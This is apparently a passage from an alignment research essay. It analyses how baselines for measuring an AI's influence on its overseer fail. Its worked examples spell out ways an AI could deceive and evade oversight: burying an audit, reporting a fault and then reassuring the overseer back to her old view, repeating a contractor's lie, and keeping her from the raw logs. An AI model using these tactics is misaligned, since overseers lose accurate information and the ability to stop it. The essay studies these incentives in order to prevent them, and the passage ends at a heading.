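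*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with delicate states, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The paper proposes calculating the AI's reward as if the delicate state had developed the way it would after a default action, so the AI gains nothing by steering it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown instructability, which requires, among other things, that the overseer asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue would be worse.

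| Definition | What it compares | With what baseline | Side-effect baseline it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant change (Zhu and colleagues) | Preferences | Preferences before the AI acted | Initial-state |
| Safe shifts, first version (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) | How much a user values the items she chose | How much she would value them with her starting preferences | Initial-state |
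| Safe shifts, second version (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) | How much a user values the items she chose | How much she would value them after random recommendations | Inaction, with random behaviour in place of no behaviour |
| Reward influence (Carroll and colleagues, 2024) | How her reward function develops | How it would develop if the AI always did nothing | Inaction |
| Unambiguous desirability (Carroll and colleagues, 2024) | Outcomes, as rated by each reward function she could have | Outcomes if the AI always did nothing | Inaction |
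| Manipulation score (Harms) | Values and power | Values and power under the null policy | Inaction |
| Harm (Richens and colleagues) | How well off a person is | How well off she would be without the action | Stepwise-inaction, roughly |
| Path-specific objective (Farquhar and colleagues) | The AI's reward | The reward with the delicate state as it would be after a default action | Stepwise-inaction, in its main version |
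| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Expected benefit to the human if the AI continues | Expected benefit if it shuts down | None |
| Odds ratio (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*) | How often beliefs change | How often they change in people who use flip cards | Inaction, estimated from other people |

The inaction baseline is the most common, but it means different things in different rows. For Harms, it means the AI exists and does nothing. Random recommendations still show the user something, and the flip cards give participants another source of information. A system could therefore count as influential in one row and harmless in another without changing its behaviour.

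The definitions also treat deviations from the baseline differently. Harms's corrigibility score penalizes a change in values, but empowerment can outweigh the penalty. The path-specific objective removes the reward for steering the delicate state but doesn't penalize changes to it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may still change that state as a by-product of pursuing something else.

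### What is different about a person

In the gridworlds, the AI affected vases, boxes and sushi. Replacing the vase with an overseer's judgment changes the problem in several ways.

Side-effect research usually treats a deviation from the baseline as a downside that the task may justify, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. But an AI whose job is to inform someone is supposed to change her beliefs, and a penalty on every change in belief would fall hardest on the most informative reports. Learning is also hard to reverse, unlike moving a vase, because an overseer who hears a claim and then a retraction remembers both.

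A robot that stands still has no effect on the vase, but an overseer who expects to hear about problems learns something when she hears nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious fault, and knows that the AI reports nine faults in ten and never raises a false alarm. If she gets no report, she should lower her estimate to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. An AI that finds a fault and keeps quiet has therefore given her strong and misleading reassurance. Yet its deviation from a baseline of doing nothing is zero, because the AI is also silent in the baseline.

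Carey and Everitt list threats, deception and withholding information as the main ways a powerful AI might manipulate people to avoid shutdown. A definition that equates inaction with the absence of influence misses withholding information. Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that an AI's inaction is hard to specify in practice, but still find the idea useful for theory. They advise more caution about influence wherever inaction is especially hard to specify.

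**People anticipate the AI.** In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 work, each list of items shown to a simulated user changes what she expects to see later. She then moves towards preferences that she expects the system to satisfy, while trying not to lose too much enjoyment under her present ones. This rule comes from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences, and real users are surely more complicated. But the rule implies that a system can change someone through what the user expects it to do next, as well as through what it has shown her. Her state under the baseline then depends on what she would expect in that imagined world.

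**Manipulation can change the preferences a person uses to judge it.** After someone accidentally breaks a vase, its owner can say whether she minds, and the accident has not changed her taste in vases. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

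In their other main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would want always to see them, even if he were to stop believing, so no policy is best by both standards. If each exposure is rated by Bob's opinion at the time, the first scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so converting him raises the total score if the AI has at least three steps.

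We can use the inaction baseline to tell that the AI changed Bob, but not whether the earlier or the later Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. For example, if the AI had introduced Bob to something he was wrong to avoid, people might side with the later Bob.

Asking the person doesn't fully solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking users beforehand how they would like to be influenced, and possibly asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. But a user asked beforehand has not yet learned whatever the AI might teach her, and by the time she is asked again, the AI may have altered her standards. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to consider whether the person would be upset to learn of the influence. It has a similar weakness, because Bob the believer might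 be grateful for the influence.

**A person's views are hidden.** Anyone can see whether a vase is broken, but designers have to infer preferences from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues (2022) inferred them by assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and tested their method on simulated users because real interactions never reveal the true preferences. Designers therefore have to estimate both what an overseer thinks now and what she would have thought otherwise.

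## What happens if the overseer's starting view is the baseline?

With the initial-state baseline, designers don't have to make the harder of these two estimates, because they need only a record of what the overseer thinks when the AI starts. But this baseline also brings back interference. Just as the AI in the gridworld took the sushi away from the customer, an AI with an overseer gains by keeping her from learning things that would change her view.

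### Why the AI gains by hiding the audit

In the earlier example, a colleague's audit raises the chance from 50% to 70% by day 3 that the overseer will stop the project, even if the AI does nothing. A silent AI therefore has a deviation of 20 points because of the colleague's work. The AI can reduce the deviation to zero by cancelling the audit's effect, for example by burying the audit in a long summary or writing a rebuttal that is just persuasive enough.

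| What the AI does | Chance that she stops the project | Deviation from her starting view |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault it found | 90% | 40 points |
| Nothing | 70% | 20 points |
| Hides or rebuts the audit | 50% | 0 points |

The AI scores higher by hiding the audit than by doing nothing whenever hiding it lowers the AI's reward, before the penalty, by less than 20λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. A designer who wanted a more cautious AI would normally raise λ, but here that makes hiding the audit more attractive.

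An AI with an initial-state penalty has a reason to interfere even if its task reward is the same whether or not the project is stopped, unlike the AI in the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues. If the audit had cleared the project and lowered the chance of a stop to 30%, the AI would have gained just as much by hiding it. The penalty applies to any departure from the overseer's first view, so it rewards the AI for keeping evidence from her, whichever way the evidence points. It would also reward the AI for shielding her from a third party's lies, but only because it doesn't distinguish a lie from an audit.

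Carroll and colleagues (2023) object that people change anyway and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. The second objection applies to the honest report in the table. Predicting what would have happened without the AI removes the 20 points due to the audit but leaves the other 20, which come from true information that the overseer would want.

The deviation measure affects how the AI interferes. Suppose it records only whether the overseer's view has changed at all. By day 3 she will have changed her mind a little whatever the AI does, so the AI receives the full penalty anyway and has no incentive to hide the audit. The penalty also does not increase, however much the AI misleads her. The unreachability measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested in the sushi world avoided interference for the same reason.

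The penalty also depends on when the overseer's view is measured. Once she decides, the chance that she stops the project is either 0% or 100%, and both are 50 points from her starting view of 50%. If the penalty continues after the decision, the AI gains by keeping her undecided, and the project continues in the meantime.

### The conspiracy example and reward lock-in

Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a formal model that shows what happens when an AI stays loyal to a person's starting view. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. That model has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the chance of each next state, and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has a whole family of reward functions:

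(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she rates the AI, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating she gives in cognitive state θ when the AI takes action a in state s and the result is s′. The rule T gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

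People in different cognitive states may rate the same event differently, so the model doesn't determine what the AI should do until a designer decides whose ratings count.

Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, is the simplest case. He stays a believer only while the AI keeps showing him the theories, and goes back to being a non-believer if it stops. His ratings for each step are:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
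|---|---|---|
| Bob as a non-believer | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

The initial-reward objective adds up the ratings that the person would give in the cognitive state he started in, θ₀:

total = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If Bob starts as a non-believer, leaving him alone for five steps scores 50 and showing him the theories at every step scores −500, so the AI leaves him alone. If he starts as a believer, showing him the theories over the same five steps scores 500 and leaving him alone scores −500, so the AI keeps showing them. If some chance event then makes him a non-believer who wants the AI to stop, the AI still scores higher by converting him back, because only his starting opinion counts.

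Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that an AI unnaturally keeps someone in a particular cognitive state. They adapted the term from worries that advanced AI might freeze the values of a whole society. Here the lock-in affects one person, and whether it harms him depends on the state he started in.

They argue that a common way of training AI comes close to this objective. Developers first learn a model of what people want, then train the AI to score well on that model over a long period. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

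### Serving the first view is different from penalising change

The initial-reward objective rates what happens by the person's initial standards. Unlike an initial-state penalty, it doesn't count changes in the person, so it sometimes favours changing him. Carroll and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being a poet wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it even after he finds that he dislikes the life. A penalty on changes in Derek would discourage the AI from pushing him.

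For Bob, the penalty and the objective lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the AI has no other reward and loses a point for every step on which Bob's cognitive state differs from his first one. The AI loses nothing by leaving him alone if he starts as a non-believer. But if he starts as a believer, it would lose a point at every step by leaving him alone, so it shows him more conspiracy theories.

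Another of their scenarios is closer to an overseer who is learning. In the video game *Overcooked*, a robot and a person make soup together, and each soup takes three onions and one plate. The person at first enjoys delivering only plates, so she values each plate at an extra point and each onion at nothing. Doing a task makes her like it more, and after delivering a single onion, she would value both at half a point. She would then want to switch to onions, because they would give her 1.5 points of enjoyment per soup and plates only 0.5. By her first standards the switch is a loss, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that a robot serving those standards would block her from ever delivering an onion, even when it would improve the team's score. They reasoned this out and did not train a robot to test it.

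An overseer who has only read an AI's summaries may be in a similar position. She thinks of reading the raw logs as a chore, but if she tried it once, she might want to do it regularly. An AI whose score depends on her original opinion gains by making sure she never opens the logs.

Like the objective, the penalty gives the AI a reason to keep a person where she started, and how much harm this does depends on her starting point. If the overseer starts with a 5% chance of stopping the project because her briefing left out known faults, the baseline protects her mistaken confidence as firmly as it would protect a well-founded view.

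Separating the overseer's values from her beliefs would help here, as it did with Harms's measure. Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it would be strange to call a change of belief about the world a change in someone's reward function. If the overseer wants to stop unsafe projects throughout, an AI that served this wish would bring her the audit. The problem arises because the baseline records a 50% chance of stopping the project, which mixes her wish for safety with what she knows on day 1. Carroll and colleagues say current methods for learning what people want don't separate values from beliefs.

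### Eight ways to decide whose ratings count

If the first view is a bad standard, a designer might try a later one, or a combination. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possibilities. The table shows what an AI would do with Bob, who starts as a non-believer, and with Derek, who starts out ambitious and isn't yet writing.

| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
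| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him, given three steps or more | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
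| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

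Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD reliably leave both men alone, and they do so by making inaction the best behaviour. They would also leave Diana alone. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but she would be glad of the nudges once she had more energy. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, so no formula based only on ratings can both help her and protect him. ParetoUD does allow the AI to act in some cases. When Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, the AI may encourage one of these careers, because every possible version of Taylor prefers either one to staying stuck.

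Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit undesirable influence or are too risk-averse to be practical, with inaction often the only optimal behaviour. Their examples are tiny and use ratings they chose themselves, so they prove that each notion can fail but not how often it would. They also say that calling an outcome a failure is a moral judgement that readers may disagree with. But the notions fail even though the designer is assumed to know every reward function and exactly how the person changes, so better data about people would not remove the problem.

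### How far the case for this baseline goes

The starting view is attractive mainly because it requires no prediction, and benchmarks that score the change from a user's first stance rely on it. It works best when the AI is the only thing that could change the overseer's mind, as in a short conversation. Krakovna and colleagues likewise say that initial-state penalties work well where the AI is the only source of change. But an overseer who follows a project for weeks also hears from auditors, colleagues and users. Comparing her current view with her starting view shows how far she has moved, but working out how much of that change the AI caused requires predicting what she would have thought without it, which the baseline was supposed to avoid.

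We also have some reason to trust the starting state of physical surroundings, because people have usually arranged a room the way they want it. Shah and others based a method for avoiding side effects on this assumption. We don't have the same reason to trust an overseer's first view of a project, because she formed it before most of the evidence came in.

The starting view is also hard to tamper with, because nothing the AI does can change it once someone has written it down. In the 2018 gridworld with an off switch, the AI left the switch alone under every penalty that used the initial-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. The result counts in the baseline's favour, since some penalties with the inaction baseline failed the same test. But an overseer also needs reasons to press the switch, and the AI can hide the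 audit while leaving the switch alone.

A record that nobody can change also goes out of date. Designers could record the overseer's view again after the audit, when it is at 70%, and the AI would no longer gain by talking her back down to 50%. But the new record would include any influence the AI had already had. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point about retraining an AI on Bob's current wishes. Once Bob firmly believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them.

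The best argument for the baseline is that people sometimes want an earlier decision to bind them. Alice gave her instruction about unhealthy food because she expected to be tempted, and an assistant that keeps to her first view will refuse when she asks for a burger. Carroll and colleagues compare such cases with economic research on self-control, where people have someone else enforce rules they set for themselves. They note that the right course of action is clear in the cases economists study.

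An overseer can make this kind of commitment. She might tell an AI on day 1 to refuse if she later asks it to skip a safety review because of a deadline. She might also commit to stopping the project if an audit finds a serious fault. These instructions settle how she will decide but still let her learn from new evidence, whereas a penalty on leaving 50% holds her to an estimate she made before the audit. Even a good rule may need exceptions. If Alice's doctor says she is dangerously underweight, the assistant should not hold her to the diet.

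Carroll and colleagues say an AI can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, but they assume the person can't switch it off. Alice might accept a diet assistant she can't switch off, but an overseer can't accept that condition because her task includes switching the AI off when the evidence calls for it.

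## What happens if the overseer's view without the AI is the baseline?

The inaction baseline removes the AI's reason to hide the audit. Without the AI, the overseer would have read the audit and reached a 70% chance of stopping the project, so the AI is now penalized for moving her away from 70%. Doing nothing produces no deviation, while burying the audit and keeping her at 50% produces a deviation of 20 percentage points. Under the initial-state baseline, burying the audit produced no deviation.

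In the gridworlds, the drawback of this improvement was offsetting. For example, the AI rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. Similarly, an AI that informs an overseer can then undo what she has learned.

### Reporting the fault, then talking her out of it

Suppose the AI earns 30 points for delivering its true report on day 1. On day 3 it loses 1 point for each percentage point by which the chance of a stop differs from 70%. (Both values are invented.)

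| What the AI does | Chance that she stops the project | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the audit | 50% | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Nothing | 70% | 0 |
| Reports the fault | 90% | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Reports the fault, then reassures her | 70% | 30 − 0 = 30 |

The AI scores highest by reporting the fault and then reassuring the overseer until the report has no effect on her decision. It may not have to lie. It could remind her that the last few faults turned out to be harmless, or dwell on the downsides of stopping, until she is back at 70%.

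If the report were worth only 15 points, the honest plan of delivering it and leaving its effect in place would score −5, which is worse than saying nothing. Delivering it and then cancelling its effect would score 15. Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because it widens the gap between the two plans that include a report.

Harms saw this problem in his own measure of manipulation, which also uses the inaction baseline. He warned that it might lead an AI to brainwash the principal, his word for the overseer, into unlearning any change in values the AI had caused. In the worked example, the true report had a manipulation score of 0.12. If the AI then talks the overseer back to 70%, the score returns to about 0. The term for lost power doesn't prevent this, because Harms also measures her power against the world without the AI, and an overseer who no longer believes the report is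 about as well informed as one who never received it.

His separate score for corrigibility partly protects the report, since it rewards the power she gains by knowing about the fault. But it multiplies all the power the AI has given her by the similarity term, which is 0.89 after the report and 1 after the reassurance. The AI therefore scores higher by erasing the report whenever this reduces that power by less than about 11%. If the AI has also given her many useful tools, losing one piece of information may well reduce it by less than that.

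Since the overseer will still remember the report, the AI has to outweigh it with more persuasion. A measure meant to discourage manipulation then scores an AI better for influencing her twice than for influencing her once.

The AI can also return the overseer to her baseline number without restoring the view behind it. In the baseline, she is at 70% because she trusts the audit. The AI could leave its own report unchanged and discredit the audit, which might bring her to 70% for different reasons. A measure that compared each of her beliefs separately would detect this, but it would also give the AI a reason to influence each one.

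The incentive extends to whatever the overseer does in response to the report. Suppose the report prompts her to order a second audit, which would raise the chance of a stop to 97%. There is no second audit in the baseline, so the AI gains by persuading her not to order one. This is offsetting, because the AI would be undoing an effect of its own report, though it resembles interference because the AI would also be blocking somebody else's work.

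### When somebody else manipulates the overseer

A world without the AI may contain people who want to mislead the overseer. Suppose a contractor is paid only while the project runs. If the AI does nothing, he will falsely tell the overseer on day 2 that the audit was botched. She will believe him, and the chance that she stops the project will fall from 70% to 30% by day 3, so the baseline is 30%. If the AI warns her and the chance stays at 70%, its deviation is 40 points, whereas letting the contractor mislead her gives a deviation of zero.

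A reader of Harms's proposal pointed out that an AI scored this way couldn't defend its principals against manipulation by others, perhaps even if they asked it to. Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't even let them protect themselves with a general tool it had built, such as a fortress. He thought that in the extreme case it might manipulate them itself, on behalf of the people who would otherwise have done so.

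The same thing can happen with the contractor. Suppose the overseer asks the AI on day 1 for a filter that blocks messages from people with a financial interest in the project. The AI builds it and earns its reward. The filter blocks the contractor's message, so the overseer stays at 70% and the AI faces a 40-point penalty. The AI can avoid the penalty by telling her itself that the audit was botched.

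An AI that lets the contractor succeed is doing what the baseline was designed to make it do, since an AI that leaves other people's effects alone will leave the bad ones alone too. In a physical example, the AI that Tong and colleagues trained walked past a figure trapped in a vat because the figure was trapped by default. Letting the contractor succeed is therefore neither interference nor offsetting. But repeating the contractor's lie is offsetting, because the AI's filter saved the overseer from the lie and the AI then causes the harm it had prevented, as it did with the vase.

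The comparison is only partly right as a definition of manipulation here. If the AI says nothing, it seems fair to conclude that the contractor manipulated the overseer and the AI did not. But the comparison also attributes 40 points of influence to an AI that warns her, and none to an AI that tells her the contractor's lie in his place.

### The AI that would have replaced this one

Harms found another problem by asking what people would do with an AI that did nothing. They would presumably switch it off and build one that worked. If the new AI then changed their values, those changes would be part of the baseline, and the real AI would have a reason to reproduce them.

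Suppose the overseer would give up on an idle monitoring system within a day and install a competitor's product. That product tends to reassure its users, so it would have brought her down to 40% by day 3. The real AI then gains 30 points by moving her from 70% to 40%, even though she has never used the other product. The longer the period over which designers compare the two worlds, the more likely the imagined one is to contain a replacement.

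The argument becomes circular if the replacement would be built in the same way as the real AI. Harms notes that if the real AI copies the brainwashing, there is more reason to expect its imagined replacements to do so too. If the real AI causes a shift of x and its replacement would cause a shift of y, the penalty depends on |x − y|. When both systems have the same design and behave alike, the penalty is zero whether they shift her by 0 points, 30 points or any other shared amount, so the baseline no longer determines how much influence is too much.

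One can construct a physical version of this problem. If the owner of an idle cleaning robot would replace it with a clumsier one that breaks a vase, the working robot gains by breaking the vase itself. This has the form of offsetting, because the robot kept the clumsy one out of the house by working. But the gridworlds contained nobody who would respond to an idle robot, whereas an overseer's job is to respond to how an AI behaves. The circularity had no counterpart in the gridworlds, because the belt carried the vase to the end of the line regardless of what anyone expected of AIs.

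Designers could stipulate that the overseer keeps the idle AI and never replaces it, but they would then have to predict the views of someone who behaves as no sensible overseer would. Harms suggested shortening the comparison to a single moment, so that the overseer has no time to install a replacement.

### Correcting a mistake and erasing a truth

People want an AI to undo some of its effects on an overseer, just as they want it to close a door it left open to the wind. Suppose the AI misreads a log on day 1 and reports a fault that doesn't exist, which raises the chance of a stop from 70% to 90%. On day 2 the AI finds its mistake and retracts the report, and the chance falls back to 70%.

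The inaction baseline rewards this retraction, as it should. But it gives the same reward to an AI that talks her out of a true report, because in both cases the chance of a stop rises from 70% to 90% and then returns to 70%. The two cases differ in whether the report was true, and the chance of a stop doesn't reflect that.

For the vase, Krakovna and colleagues proposed letting the task reward protect the wanted effect. The equivalent here is to reward the AI for what the overseer knows instead of for delivering the report. Suppose it earns the 30 points only if she still accepts on day 3 that the fault exists. It then scores 30 − 20 = 10 if it leaves the true report alone, and 0 if it talks her out of believing in the fault.

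This protects the overseer's belief in the fault, but the AI can still persuade her that the fault is no reason to stop the project. The chance of a stop then returns to 70%, and the AI scores 30 again. To prevent this, the designer would also have to reward the right response to the fault, which comes close to making the overseer's decision for her.

The reward also has to depend on whether the report is true. If an AI earns points whenever the overseer believes its report, it has a reason to make false reports convincing and to keep her from discovering its mistakes. It would no longer retract its report about the log it misread. Rewarding only true beliefs avoids this if somebody can check which beliefs are true, but an overseer often relies on an AI because she can't check for herself.

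In the vase world, the designer could easily state the purpose of the task, which was for the vase to end up whole. The purpose of informing an overseer is for her to change her mind for good reasons and not bad ones. To write a reward for this, a designer needs to tell which changes of belief are legitimate, and the definition of manipulation was supposed to make that possible. The remedy can still work for narrow tasks, where the designer can name in advance what the overseer should end up knowing, such as the result of a particular test, and can check that she knows it. The reward can then protect that knowledge.

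Another reader of Harms's proposal suggested letting the instruction determine how much influence is acceptable. If someone asks for a philosophy lesson, the AI should influence her values about as much as an ordinary lesson would. It should neither steer her nor take special care to leave her opinions unchanged. The baseline would then be a typical performance of the task instead of inaction.

Harms thought this might work but worried about the details. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to AIs that brainwash their principals. An AI asked for a philosophy lesson might use up its allowance of influence on a deal with him. The reader answered that both the amount and the kind of influence should be unsurprising for the task. That would rule out the deal, but it relies on a shared understanding of how a philosophy teacher ought to behave. People may have one for something as familiar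 as a lesson. It is less clear what an ordinary amount of influence would be when an AI reports on whether its own project should continue.

### Facts that change what people want

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that comparing a person's values with those she would have under the null policy is an even worse stopgap than Harms admitted. He objects that even straightforwardly true information can change what a person wants. If so, the penalty could apply to almost anything useful an AI might tell someone.

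Harms replied in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not her plans. If an AI tells him that a shop is closed, he will no longer go there, but he will still care about the same things. He gave an example from the previous evening, when he had planned to drive home through a small town but took a detour because an accident had closed the road. Learning about the accident changed his route but not how he judged the possible outcomes. He said the AI shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

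Byrnes had considered only two options. An AI could avoid changing what the person is trying to do right now, which would mean keeping quiet about the shop, or it could avoid changing what she would want after endless ideal reflection. After Harms described a middle ground, Byrnes added a note to his post saying he might have overstated his objection. He still didn't expect the distinction between a person's values and her plans to help his own work. He has ideas for giving a brain-like AI simple, concrete goals, but this distinction is complicated and abstract.

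The reply removes some of the offsetting. If the overseer wants safe projects throughout, the report of a fault changes only her plan. Her values are the same as they would have been without the AI, so the AI gains nothing by erasing the report. But a false report also changes only her plan, so the measure depends on its power term to detect the lie.

The distinction between values and plans also doesn't track whether influence is good or bad. Harms's stories about pigs could all be true, and he said he worries about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. Suppose the overseer asks to see complaints from people the project has hurt. She reads them and comes to care more about those people and less about her deadline. Her values have changed because of true information she asked for, and many people would think she had changed for the better. Under the null-policy comparison,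 the AI gains by making her care less again.

A footnote to Harms's example of the pigs has the same implication. He allows the AI to tell such an emotional story if it is needed to counteract some other pressure and keep him closer to how he would be if the AI had done nothing. Whether the AI may tell the story therefore depends on whether it moves him toward the baseline or away from it.

### What she would conclude after long reflection

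Byrnes also considers a baseline of what the person would eventually figure out on her own, given infinite time and good circumstances for thinking. An AI would be manipulating her if it pushed her away from those conclusions, and counselling her if it pushed her towards them.

Suppose that the overseer, with unlimited time, would find the fault herself and be certain to stop the project. The baseline is then 100%.

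| What the AI does | Chance that she stops the project | Distance from her view without the AI (70%) | Distance from her view after reflection (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Reports the fault | 90% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Reports the fault, then reassures her | 70% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Reports a much worse fault than it found | 100% | 30 points | 0 points |

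The AI no longer gains by cancelling its own report. It can also warn the overseer about the contractor, because with enough time she would have seen through him. The problem of the replacement AI disappears too, as long as good circumstances for thinking don't include a competitor's product that reassures her.

But the exaggerated report now scores better than the honest one. The distance depends only on where she ends up, so a lie that takes her all the way to the right decision gets no penalty. Measuring only the direction of the push, as Byrnes describes it, would not solve this, because the lie pushes her toward the right decision.

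Byrnes lists several more difficulties in a footnote, though he says he hasn't thought about them much. The result of reflection may not be well defined, and a person given infinite time might go mad. If there is a result, we may not like it, since we don't know what share of people would reach true beliefs even under ideal conditions. He also asks whether this defines manipulation or sets a different goal for AI, closer to teaching it the whole of human values. For Harms, part of the appeal of corrigibility was that designers would not need to understand those values in advance.

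Another question in the footnote is whether an AI that used this baseline would still be corrigible today. This is the most serious difficulty for an overseer. Nobody can observe what she would conclude after endless reflection, so the AI must rely on its own prediction. If it predicts that she would let it keep running, it will treat her wish to stop it as a mistake and have an incentive to change her mind. Overseers need to be able to stop an AI partly because such predictions may be wrong.

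A person's reflection might also lead her to different conclusions depending on what she happens to encounter first. The comments on Byrnes's post describe, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that tries to handle this by imagining many futures instead of one. The AI considers all the actions it could take and the future selves the person might become after each. It takes an action only if these selves approve of it on the whole. Suppose the AI could show her an advertisement so persuasive that she would want a world full of paperclips. Most of her possible future selves never see the advertisement. They can ask an honest AI what showing it would lead to, and almost all of them hate the answer, so the AI doesn't show it.

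Suppose the AI can choose experiences that change how much she cares about cats relative to dogs. The first moves her by 1/2 in either direction, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, so the order matters. An AI that picked them freely could move her almost a full unit either way. If each direction is equally likely at every step, her possible future selves are spread evenly between −1 and +1, and their simple average is where she started.

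The result is less clear if there is only one such experience and it moves her a full unit towards cats. Giving equal weight to the selves who have it and those who never do would move her by half a unit. But one could give less weight to the selves who have it if the experience would be complicated to arrange, or more if it would be complicated to avoid. The proposal therefore replaces a single uncertain prediction with a choice of weights, which determines how far the AI may move her.

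Another comment on the post proposes a way to decide which changes of mind should count as reflection. It draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people ideally treat their future opinions as better than their present ones, with exceptions such as opinions they would reach by forgetting things, getting drunk or being gaslit. The commenter calls a change legitimate if the person can defer to the resulting opinion in this way, and suggests training a fast AI to predict where a slow but trusted process of deliberation would lead. This would avoid the need for infinite time but would not settle which processes people should trust, and the commenter expects the answer to that to be as complex as human values themselves. Byrnes found "legitimate" a more helpful word than "not manipulating", but said it describes a complex mixture of things that people want when they learn from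 an AI. A designer would have to sort through that mixture before using reflection as a baseline.

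## Does it help to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment?

Long reflection puts the baseline far into an imagined future, but Harms also tried a comparison lasting a single minute. He described an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute. With a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ it takes no action for that minute, and otherwise it acts normally. The baseline for a person's values is the AI's prediction of what those values would be if it had just taken no action for a minute.

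The freeze is far too rare to interrupt the AI's work. Over the whole age of the universe, about 7 × 10¹⁵ minutes, the chance of even one freeze would be below one in a hundred trillion. But the possibility of a freeze gives "doing nothing" a definite meaning in the real world, where everything the AI did earlier has still happened. The result is a stepwise-inaction baseline for human values, which amounts to whatever the person values now, when the AI isn't acting on her.

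This removes the pressure to copy influence from an imagined replacement, because an overseer wouldn't replace a monitoring system that stalled for a minute.

The AI can also help her resist other people's influence without being penalized, as with the message filter she requested. When the AI switches the filter on, her views are the same as if it had done nothing. When the contractor sends his false message on day 2, the filter is already running in both branches of the comparison, so the AI isn't penalized for her staying at 70% instead of falling to 30%. If the AI repeated the contractor's lie, the penalty would be 40 points.

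Harms conceded that over time the person's values may still end up far from where they would have been if the AI had always done nothing. This can happen because each comparison starts from the person as she is at that moment. He also acknowledged that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them from minute to minute.

### Talking her out of a true report no longer pays

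Harms applied the freeze to values, but a designer could make the same kind of comparison for the overseer's decision. The overseer decides on day 3, so the table below adds inaction rollouts that run until that day. Harms's version has no such rollouts. As before, the AI earns 30 points for delivering a report and loses 1 point for each percentage point of deviation. The inaction penalty applies once, on day 3.

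| What the AI does | Chance that she stops the project | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise-inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a real fault | 90% | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Reports a real fault, then reassures her | 70% | 30 − 0 = 30 | 30 − 20 − 20 = −10 |
| Reports a fault by mistake and says no more | 90% | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
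| Reports a fault by mistake, then retracts | 70% | 30 − 0 = 30 | 30 − 20 − 20 = −10 |

Once the AI has delivered the true report, the baseline for its next action is 90%. If it then reassures her until she is back at 70%, that counts as a new 20-point deviation, so offsetting the report's effect makes the AI's score worse.

The general reason is easy to write down. Let p₀ be the chance of a stop if the AI never acts, and pₖ the chance if it does nothing more after its k-th action. If the predictions are accurate, the two penalties after n actions are

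inaction: |pₙ − p₀|

stepwise: |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + … + |pₙ − pₙ₋₁|

The inaction penalty depends on how far the overseer ends up from where she would have been if the AI had never acted. The stepwise penalty depends on the total distance she travels, which the AI can't reduce by moving her back.

This baseline doesn't make an AI more likely to report faults. If the report earned less than 20 points, the AI would still score higher by staying silent. The overseer would be spared the reassurance but would never hear about the fault.

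### Mistakes stay uncorrected

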